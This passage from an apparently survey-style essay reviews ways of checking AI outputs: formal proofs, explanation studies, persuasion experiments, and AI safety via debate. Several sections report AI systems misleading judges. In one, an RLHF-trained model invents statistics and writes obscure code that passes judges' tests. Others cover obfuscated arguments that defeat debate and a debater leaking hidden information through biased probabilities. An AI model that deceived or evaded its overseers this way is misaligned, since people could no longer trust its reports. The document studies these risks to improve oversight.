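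Peter Woit of Columbia University then objected in a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, that the code proves existence only in a weak sense that the official problem description explicitly excludes. To prove existence, mathematicians build a series of approximations to the theory and try to show that they settle down to a limit. A compactness argument can show that some selection from the series has a limit without showing what that limit is like.

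For example, the sequence 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, ... stays between 0 and 1, so some selection of its terms must approach a single value. But the odd-numbered terms approach 0.1 and the even-numbered ones 0.9, so knowing that a limit exists is not enough to determine which value to use. Similarly, a limit of approximations to Yang-Mills theory might lack the properties that physicists need. Under the official description, a compactness argument is therefore acceptable only if it comes with proofs about the limit, such as a proof of the mass gap. According to Woit, OpenAI had not supplied any such proofs.

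Woit is a harsh critic of hype in physics, and he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. But his main point doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, since anyone with the right training can compare the official wording with the theorem in the code. Running Lean again would not settle the dispute, because the code can be valid and still prove less than the announcement claimed.

A written explanation can also differ from the proof the program checked. In September OpenAI published a paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the argument in the paper did not match the Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who trusted the paper because of the Lean check would have been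 relying on a check of a different argument.

### Proofs about systems in the world

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) want proofs about actions as well as theorems. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, they propose proof-carrying output, in which an AI system attaches a machine-checkable proof to each answer. An authority such as a tax office publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate, and an answer y to a signed input x complies if φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting, whoever relies on the answer runs independent checkers on the proof and records an encrypted commitment to the question, the rule, the answer and the proof in a ledger that nobody can alter. They reveal the proof only if an auditor asks for it.

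Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking that a self-driving car follows the rules, and making recommendations transparent. How much choice the system keeps depends on the rule. If the tax code fixes one amount for a given set of documents, only that answer passes. A rule for cars will usually accept many ways of driving, so the system can choose among them. Avni and colleagues leave several problems outside the scheme, including free-form prose, forged inputs and mistakes in the rule itself.

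Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that people should run powerful AI systems only with proof that the systems meet human specifications, and that some hardware should refuse to run code without such a proof. People would not need to trust whoever wrote the proof, even a superintelligent AI, because a small, simple program can check it. They also suggested using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, since proving things about the network itself is much harder.

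In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark, Omohundro and others divided the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm. Dalrymple brought the same approach to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

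The main objection is that such a proof is only as good as its world model. Suppose an AI system controls a water tank 10 metres deep and opens a drain when the water reaches 8 metres. The drain takes three minutes to open fully. In a model where the water never rises faster than 0.5 metres a minute, it reaches at most 9.5 metres, and a program can check the proof that the tank never overflows. If a storm makes the water rise at 0.8 metres a minute, it reaches 10.4 metres and the tank overflows, even though every step of the proof is valid. Engineers can include storms in the model, allow a wider margin, or install a sensor that hands control to a simple backup when the water rises faster than expected. These precautions work for hazards somebody has thought of. A model of a tank needs only a few quantities, but a proof about an AI system that talks to people would need a model of how people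 respond to what they read.

A second difficulty is writing the specification. "The tank does not overflow" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a formal definition of harm to a person or a society. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how serious this is. Christiano had suggested asking a boxed AI system to design a safe successor and prove it safe. Yudkowsky replied that the proof techniques he had in mind were meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions as an AI system modified itself, and would not work on a finished system supplied by a hostile superintelligence. He thought it very unlikely that people could check such a system before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. He thought the question was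 whether people have a formal language that can define "safe", and conceded that finding one might be as hard as the original problem.

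## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Most questions that people ask AI systems have no formal statement that a program could check, so a person has to judge the answer. Many studies have tested whether explanations help by showing some people an AI system's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. Explanations have often made people more willing to accept an answer, but have only sometimes made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

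### Explanations that work as certificates

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a simple account of these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only as far as it lets that person verify the answer. In their example, an AI system says whether a maze has a way from the entrance to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. Without the drawing, a person has to search the maze or trust the system. Fok and Weld compare the path to a colouring of a graph, which is hard to find and easy to check. A valid path confirms the "yes", but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove it wrong, because the maze may have another way through.

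Suppose a system classifies film reviews as positive or negative and explains each answer by highlighting the words that influenced it most. In Fok and Weld's example, a review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. The system highlights the praise and answers "positive". The reader can discover the mistake only by reading the rest of the review. A list of influential features has the same weakness when a system predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It shows how the system reached its answer, but the reader still has to work out whether the answer is right. No explanation could establish whether the defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that neither the system nor the reader can know.

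For a different question, the same kind of highlighting can be a certificate. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the system highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm, that sentence is enough to verify the answer.

A certificate also does not have to describe how the system found its answer. The path through the maze would be just as good if the system had guessed the exit and worked backwards. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the system's reasoning matters less than whether people can use it to check the answer. On this view, a language model's written reasoning can still be useful, even though such reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model.

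Even a system that is usually wrong can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine one that names the right category for an image only 10% of the time, but always gives an explanation that shows people whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone can accept the system's correct answers and classify the other images herself, which makes her 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accurate. If the system gave answers without explanations, she would do best to ignore it.

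A small change to a question can leave people unable to fully verify the answer from an explanation. Suppose a maze has three exits and people want to know which one has the shortest path. Fok and Weld predict that drawing a path to one exit would hardly help, while drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. People could then check that the three paths are valid and compare their lengths, but they would still have to trust that the system hadn't missed a shorter one.

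To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations in 24 of these tests did not let people verify the answer. In only three of the 24 did a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, and those three teams also did so without the explanations. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in the other five tests did allow verification, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. A pattern this neat is suspect because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves when the studies' results were already known, and some of their decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they count written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for questions about a long document.

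### Beer reviews and mazes

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions of the kind used in the American law school admission test (LSAT). The study used examples on which the AI system was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT questions), which gave each a chance to correct the other.

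Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked alone, another saw the system's answer with a confidence figure, such as 62.7%, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted text for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. They reached 89% when shown the system's answer and its confidence, and 88% when shown highlighted words as well, which is not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either, even when a person had written or chosen them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations of the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, highlighting raised accuracy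 by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes on their own and learned to rely on the system less.

On the LSAT questions, people who saw expert explanations were about as accurate as those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, but more of them said the AI's help was useful (63% versus 45%). When the system was unsure, the explanations also included an argument for a second answer.

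Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a more hopeful result with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Each maze had four exits, only one of which people could reach from the start. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the named exit, and others also saw a highlighted line leading to it, which went through a wall whenever the system was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the system's wrong answers that people accepted.

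In the first of five studies, with 340 participants, the line made no detectable difference on mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. On 50 × 50 mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

The second study replaced the line with a written list of the same steps, such as "left, up, right". People who saw the list relied on wrong answers as much as people who saw no explanation. The list and the line contain the same information, but the list is more tedious to follow. If a path has 200 steps and each step goes in one of four directions, either version needs at most 400 bits. In the third study, one group of 15 people saw a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. In the fourth study, with 114 participants, people also accepted fewer wrong answers if they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead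 of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by the effort of checking. People weigh that effort against the risk of accepting a wrong answer, and an explanation changes their behaviour only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Suppose a maze takes t seconds to solve and c seconds to check by tracing the line, and the system is right a fraction a of the time. Someone who traces every line, and solves the maze only when the line fails, takes an average of c + (1 − a)t seconds per maze. This is faster than solving every maze only if c is less than a × t. If a large maze takes 60 seconds to solve and 10 to check, and the system is right 80% of the time, the average is 10 + 12 = 22 seconds. If a small maze takes 5 seconds to solve and 4 to check, the average at the same accuracy is 4 + 1 = 5 seconds, so checking saves no time.

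This also explains the beer review results. People spent about 17 seconds on each review, mostly reading it. They had to read the whole review to find out whether the highlighted words represented it fairly, so checking the highlights took about as much work as judging the review themselves. The LSAT arguments had the same problem, because people can't tell whether an argument for one option is sound without thinking through the question.

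Participants in the maze study never saw a confidence figure, so the study shows that a line can be better than a bare answer on a hard maze, but not whether a line is better than an answer with a reliable confidence figure.

### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the people alone and the AI system alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed how well the combination performed.

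This null result is an average over all kinds of explanations. If Fok and Weld are right, few of those explanations were certificates, so the average could hide a real benefit in a few experiments.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on whether people or the AI system were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat either alone by 0.46. When the system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54. One of the experiments they pooled shows both patterns. In sorting pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were only 55% accurate, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people overseeing a system that is better than they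 are would probably be worse at judging when to trust it.

Most of those experiments used older systems that could only classify or predict. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern had barely changed. People with AI help scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also measured the AI system alone, people with AI help scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

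The finding about explanations did change in the new analysis. People gained more from the AI's help in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This does not establish that the explanations caused the difference, because the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these findings as exploratory.

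A larger gain in accuracy over people working alone also does not mean that people caught more errors. Suppose people are right 60% of the time and the AI system 90%. If they accept every answer because the explanations are fluent, their accuracy rises by 30 points, although they haven't caught any of the system's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues matched their system's accuracy to people's own to avoid this.

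### Explanations for wrong answers

Nobody can draw a valid path to the wrong exit of a maze, but it is easy to write a plausible reason for a false claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much more convincing such reasons make an AI system's verdict. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict and the person could revise the rating. Half the people saw only "true" or "false", while the other half also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

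On the news headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered their belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, so the bare verdict accounts for about 70% of the total shift in both cases. Removing the explanation would have weakened the deception but still left people badly misled, because they could not check a bare "true" either.

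People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation did not logically support its verdict, so some of them were checking the logic. This flaw in the logic made no significant difference to belief in true headlines. People who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected from deception, and people who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

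The experiment relies on the researchers' own labels for which statements are true, and at least one label is wrong. In a published example from the trivia set, they labeled the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The figures above come from the news headlines, so this mistake does not affect them, but it shows that even people designing a study of deception can accept a false claim that sounds right.

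GPT-3 was completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because...", not trying to fool anyone, and the researchers selected from the results. But a system rewarded whenever people approve of its answers has an incentive to become convincing. Companies commonly train language models in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. The model can increase its reward by giving more answers that are correct or that only seem correct.

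Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. On reading questions, 35 judges saw which of two answers about a long passage the model chose and its argument for that choice, then had three minutes to choose an answer themselves. On programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The judges saw work from the model before and after training, without knowing which was which. They approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of its answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted.

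| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Arguments that resemble ones people had rated convincing | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions | Answers that resemble ones chatbot users had preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, judges accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers on the reading questions. They would have accepted half by guessing at random, so the arguments left them worse off on those questions.

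Wen and colleagues read the model's work to see how training had changed it. On the reading questions, the trained model invented authoritative-looking statistics and quotations, and argued consistently for one answer where the untrained model had sometimes contradicted itself. Its programs became harder to read, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its errors were easier to spot.

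Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and let the model easily earn rewards without doing the task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the full version of their post, they call their evidence partial, though they think the bugs alone threaten the conclusions. In a LessWrong version, they say they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

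If Chandna and colleagues are right, the table may show the effect of a badly flawed reward rather than of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues also found some evidence that the reward matters. When they rewarded the model for being correct, its wrong answers misled judges far less often.

### Persuasion at length

A system that converses with a reader has a wider channel than one that writes a single argument, because it can also respond to each doubt as the reader raises it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less.

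According to Hackenburg and colleagues, these methods worked because the models could quickly find information and use it strategically. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This gives designers of output channels a reason to worry about long messages in particular, since a system that can only answer "yes" cannot bring up any facts, true or false.

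*Levers* compares models with one another, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary online participants, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Earlier systems had not matched professional debaters, but in this study the AI was more persuasive than the experts. Political opinions often have no right answer, so neither set of experiments shows how often a persuasive system could get people to accept a factual error. The experiments do suggest that a reader's skill in argument is not much of a safeguard, if even champion debaters are less persuasive than the system.

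### A confidence figure instead of reasons

On all three of Bansal's tasks, people did as well with an answer and a confidence figure as with an answer and an explanation, and the figure takes far fewer bits. A figure from 50.0% to 100.0% has 501 possible values, so it adds about 9 bits to a one-bit verdict. A two-sentence explanation of 200 characters could use up to 950 bits.

The confidence figure worked because it showed people where to look for mistakes. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews in half by how confident the system was. The system made eight mistakes in each set, seven of them in the less confident half. On the beer reviews, someone who accepted all 25 of the more confident answers would get 24 right. If they judged the other 25 without help, at the 82% accuracy of people working alone, they would get another 20.5 right on average, for a total of 44.5 out of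 50, or 89%. People who saw the confidence figure averaged exactly this score. Nobody knows whether they worked this way, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that the figure alone could account for the whole improvement.

There is little evidence about mistakes because participants saw so few different ones. Everyone who judged beer reviews saw the same eight wrong answers, and everyone who took the LSAT questions saw the same seven. Hundreds of people responded, but a different set of mistakes might have given a different result, as the book reviews did.

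The system's raw confidence figures were unreliable, so Bansal and colleagues corrected them by comparing them with the right answers to other reviews. After the correction, about 80% of the answers given a figure of 80% should be right. The corrected figure reflects how often the system was right at each confidence level in the past, so it is weak evidence on unfamiliar questions or when the system has aims of its own.

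### Questions beyond the judge

People most need help when a system has more knowledge than they do, may be deceptive, and answers a question they cannot settle alone. None of these experiments combined all three conditions. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose an AI system that was no better than their participants. Vasconcelos and colleagues used a simulated system whose highlighted path always revealed its mistakes to anyone who followed it. Danry's system did deceive people, but it used short explanations from an old model about statements they could have looked up. Wen's judges lacked time more than knowledge, since other readers with no time limit had established the right answers to the same questions.

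A stronger deceiver would weaken rationales more than certificates. However clever the system that drew a path through a maze, a person can trace the path and see whether it is valid, even if they could never have found it themselves. The weakness of certificates is that people may not bother to check them, as the written lists of steps show. A rationale is only as safe as the reader's ability to resist it, and the persuasion experiments suggest that systems are catching up with that ability.

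Wen's experiment comes closest to the hard case, because the training rewarded the model for being convincing. But both versions of the model always gave the judges an argument or a program to examine. No group saw only the model's chosen answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the judges would have done better without the arguments.

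## Does it help if two systems argue, or if each person reads only a small part?

Each judge in Wen's experiment read one system's work, and nobody pointed out its mistakes. Two proposals accept that people need explanations and try to make them safer by limiting what each person reads. In debate, a rival system attacks the explanation, and the judge reads only the points that the two systems dispute. In low-bandwidth oversight, many people each read only a fragment of the explanation, meant to be too short to manipulate them.

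### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with four rules:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping the other.

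"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali", which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither system can say anything more to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has read four short statements, whereas a full comparison of the two places would fill pages.

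The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a false statement gives the rival an easy way to win, and two systems that train against each other should both learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question.

The systems need to debate only during training. Afterwards, people can take the system's answer without a debate, so the everyday output channel can be as narrow as they like. But they are then relying again on an answer without supporting arguments, and on the training having worked.

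Limiting the length of statements is also a safety measure. Irving and colleagues accept that a strong system with bad aims might talk a person into something dangerous, but think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough. If the attempt takes several statements, the rival system can win by pointing it out. They concede that the rival's warning does not help if the first successful attempt sets the system free.

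### What a judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast program to see how much a debate could settle. With only one system, the program can settle questions in NP by checking a certificate the system provides. If a rival may reply, the program can settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and each further statement adds another level. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs reach.

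For example, there are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose one system, the claimant, outputs a count of seven.

1. The claimant has to divide its total between the numbers from 0 to 7 and those from 8 to 15. The true counts are 4 and 2. It says 4 and 3.
2. The rival points to the upper half. The claimant has to divide the 3 between 8–11 and 12–15, where the true counts are 1 and 1. It says 1 and 2.
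3. The rival points to 12–15. The claimant says that 12–13 contains one prime, which is true, and that 14–15 contains one, which is false.
4. The rival points to 14–15, and the claimant has to name a prime there. It says 15.

The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so the rival wins. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge does 100 additions and tests one number. In an interactive proof, the verifier uses random choices to catch a false count. Here the rival decides where to look, so the judge needs no random choices and does not have to trust either system.

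This works only if the rival knows the true count for every range, however large. Irving and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and describe the results as analogies rather than predictions about real systems.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Their one experiment with machine-learning systems used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One program had to name the correct digit, and the other chose a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six, and the judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

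When the judge saw six randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest program won only 74.4% of the debates with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand on random sets of pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to arguments. The judge's task also got easier in one respect, because choosing between two digits instead of ten raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 50%. On the other hand, the lying program could pick whichever of the nine false digits worked best. Both programs could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them, whereas a debater using words can also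 make false statements.

Irving and colleagues also built a website for a similar game, in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. In informal games, the team found that lying was extremely difficult. For example, if the honest player said that a small rectangle held the cat's green eye, the liar could call it a blade of grass, but then the pixels above or below it should also have been green.

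### Trials with people and weaker models as judges

Later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main results. Parrish and co-authors (2022) found that short debates did not help judges answer reading questions when the judges lacked full access to the text. Michael and co-authors (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate did better than consultancy. Khan and co-authors (2024) used the same arrangement and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Kenton and co-authors (2024) also tested questions where the debaters had no extra text, and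 found that debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

These results suggest that debate helps most when the debaters can quote evidence the judge lacks. Quotations from a hidden text work much like revealed pixels, since a debater can choose which ones to show but cannot easily make them up.

The comparison also depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse under consultancy in these experiments when researchers gave the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed an adviser that was right 95% of the time would also be right 95% of the time. Consultancy therefore tests what happens when an adviser may well be trying to mislead, which is the case that worries safety researchers. In Michael's experiment, many human judges went wrong because the adviser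 obscured the relevant evidence.

Two newer trials tested people who might already hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to assess claims about it. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started out with a false general belief about their topic. Every participant chose between two specific claims, read a debate or questioned an adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the adviser. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate was about 600 words long.

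| Trial | Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | All human judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Human judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
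| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

In both trials, people became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing from one adviser (consultancy). The gain in Carro's trial is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished at 57.6%. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy could easily be chance.

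Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. When Carro and colleagues did this, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

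Model judges matter because human time is expensive, and Irving and colleagues expected models that predict human verdicts to judge most debates during training. Results for model judges are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy under both methods, though the drop after debate was not statistically significant. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

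Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false general belief before judging. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after it heard from one adviser. With a true belief, its accuracy rose slightly after a debate, from 91.4% to 93.4%, but fell from 92% to 75% after it heard from one adviser. One possible reason is that a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes, which makes the judge harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

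Debate also gets less reliable as the gap between the systems and their judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players, and estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseen system is 400 points stronger than its overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score 10 points out of 11. The estimate comes from debates between models about a single set of questions, so the exact figure means little for other tasks.

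In all these trials, the researchers told at least one side to defend a falsehood. In the game Irving and colleagues designed, both systems may give the same answer, and neither has to lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compared debaters that chose their positions with debaters that were assigned theirs. If a model argues less well for something it does not believe, the truth has an advantage in trials with assigned sides, but further training in persuasion could remove that advantage.

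Researchers have also begun to use debate for training, its original purpose. Carro and colleagues report that one team trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, and that the debaters became more accurate on mathematical problems but also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and co-authors reported in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task) compared with standard training on another model's feedback.

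### Arguments too large to check

In 2020, AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described a more basic weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines it as a debater's ability to win with a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

Suppose the claimant supports a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which every step looks plausible but one is flawed. The rival can detect that the conclusion is false, which means some step must be flawed, but finding that step would take more computing power than either system has. If the rival challenges a step at random, it picks the flawed one 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and sides with the claimant.

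The judge cannot take the rival's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest rival could say the same about a sound argument. The claimant can use this trick even on an easy question by breaking it into subclaims that are hard or impossible to settle, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains. The prime-counting debate avoids the problem only because the rival is powerful enough to know every count.

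One response is to have both systems follow a fixed procedure that the rival can also carry out. This is doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2024. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the version in which some steps depend on human judgement, which varies from person to person:

1. The claimant works through the procedure, and states the probability that each step comes out as "yes".
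2. Both systems supply random numbers, which together decide the outcome according to that probability, so neither can choose it.
3. The rival either accepts the probability or stops the debate and disputes it.
4. If the rival disputes it, the judge samples human answers to that one step many times and compares the result with the claimant's figure.

Because the procedure is fixed, the rival can repeat each step and find where the claimant went wrong. The number of human answers the judge needs does not grow with the length of the procedure, but the constants in this proof require more than 19 million samples even when small errors in individual steps barely affect the result. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer samples.

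A fixed procedure does not help when the claimant invents its own way of breaking up the question. Prover-estimator debate is meant for that case. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover can then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues about that subclaim.

In the example with 100 steps, the estimator no longer has to find the bad step. It can assign each step a 99% chance of being right. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is too low, and it has no good way to do this if it can't tell which step is bad either.

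But the same reply can defeat a sound argument. If all 100 steps are true, each estimate of 99% is only one percentage point too low, which may be too small an error for a judge to detect. The prover-estimator guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions aren't overturned by small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. An honest prover whose argument is unstable has to find a stable one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a more recent protocol that is meant to give the stronger guarantee Irving and colleagues originally wanted, in which a debater's best strategy is the same whatever its opponent does.

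These theorems describe idealized debaters, but real ones have to learn to debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should therefore centre on learning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and says that many of its other details depend on future research.

### Honest debaters with something else to say

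Even if a protocol always produces the right verdict, the winning debater can still choose which evidence to present. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants people to blame the maintenance crew can win honestly by choosing evidence of danger that also points to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes away blaming the crew, which nobody had asked about and the rival had no reason to dispute.

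They measured this freedom in doubly-efficient debate. The claimant knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and shifts each probability it reports slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. The rival has to tolerate small errors because its own estimates are inexact. In the case that needed 19 million samples, the claimant can shift every probability by nearly 1/2,400 and still win almost as often as an honest claimant. The information revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, so leaking much of this one bit with shifts of that size would take millions of steps. Short debates therefore leak little in this way, but much longer ones could leak more.

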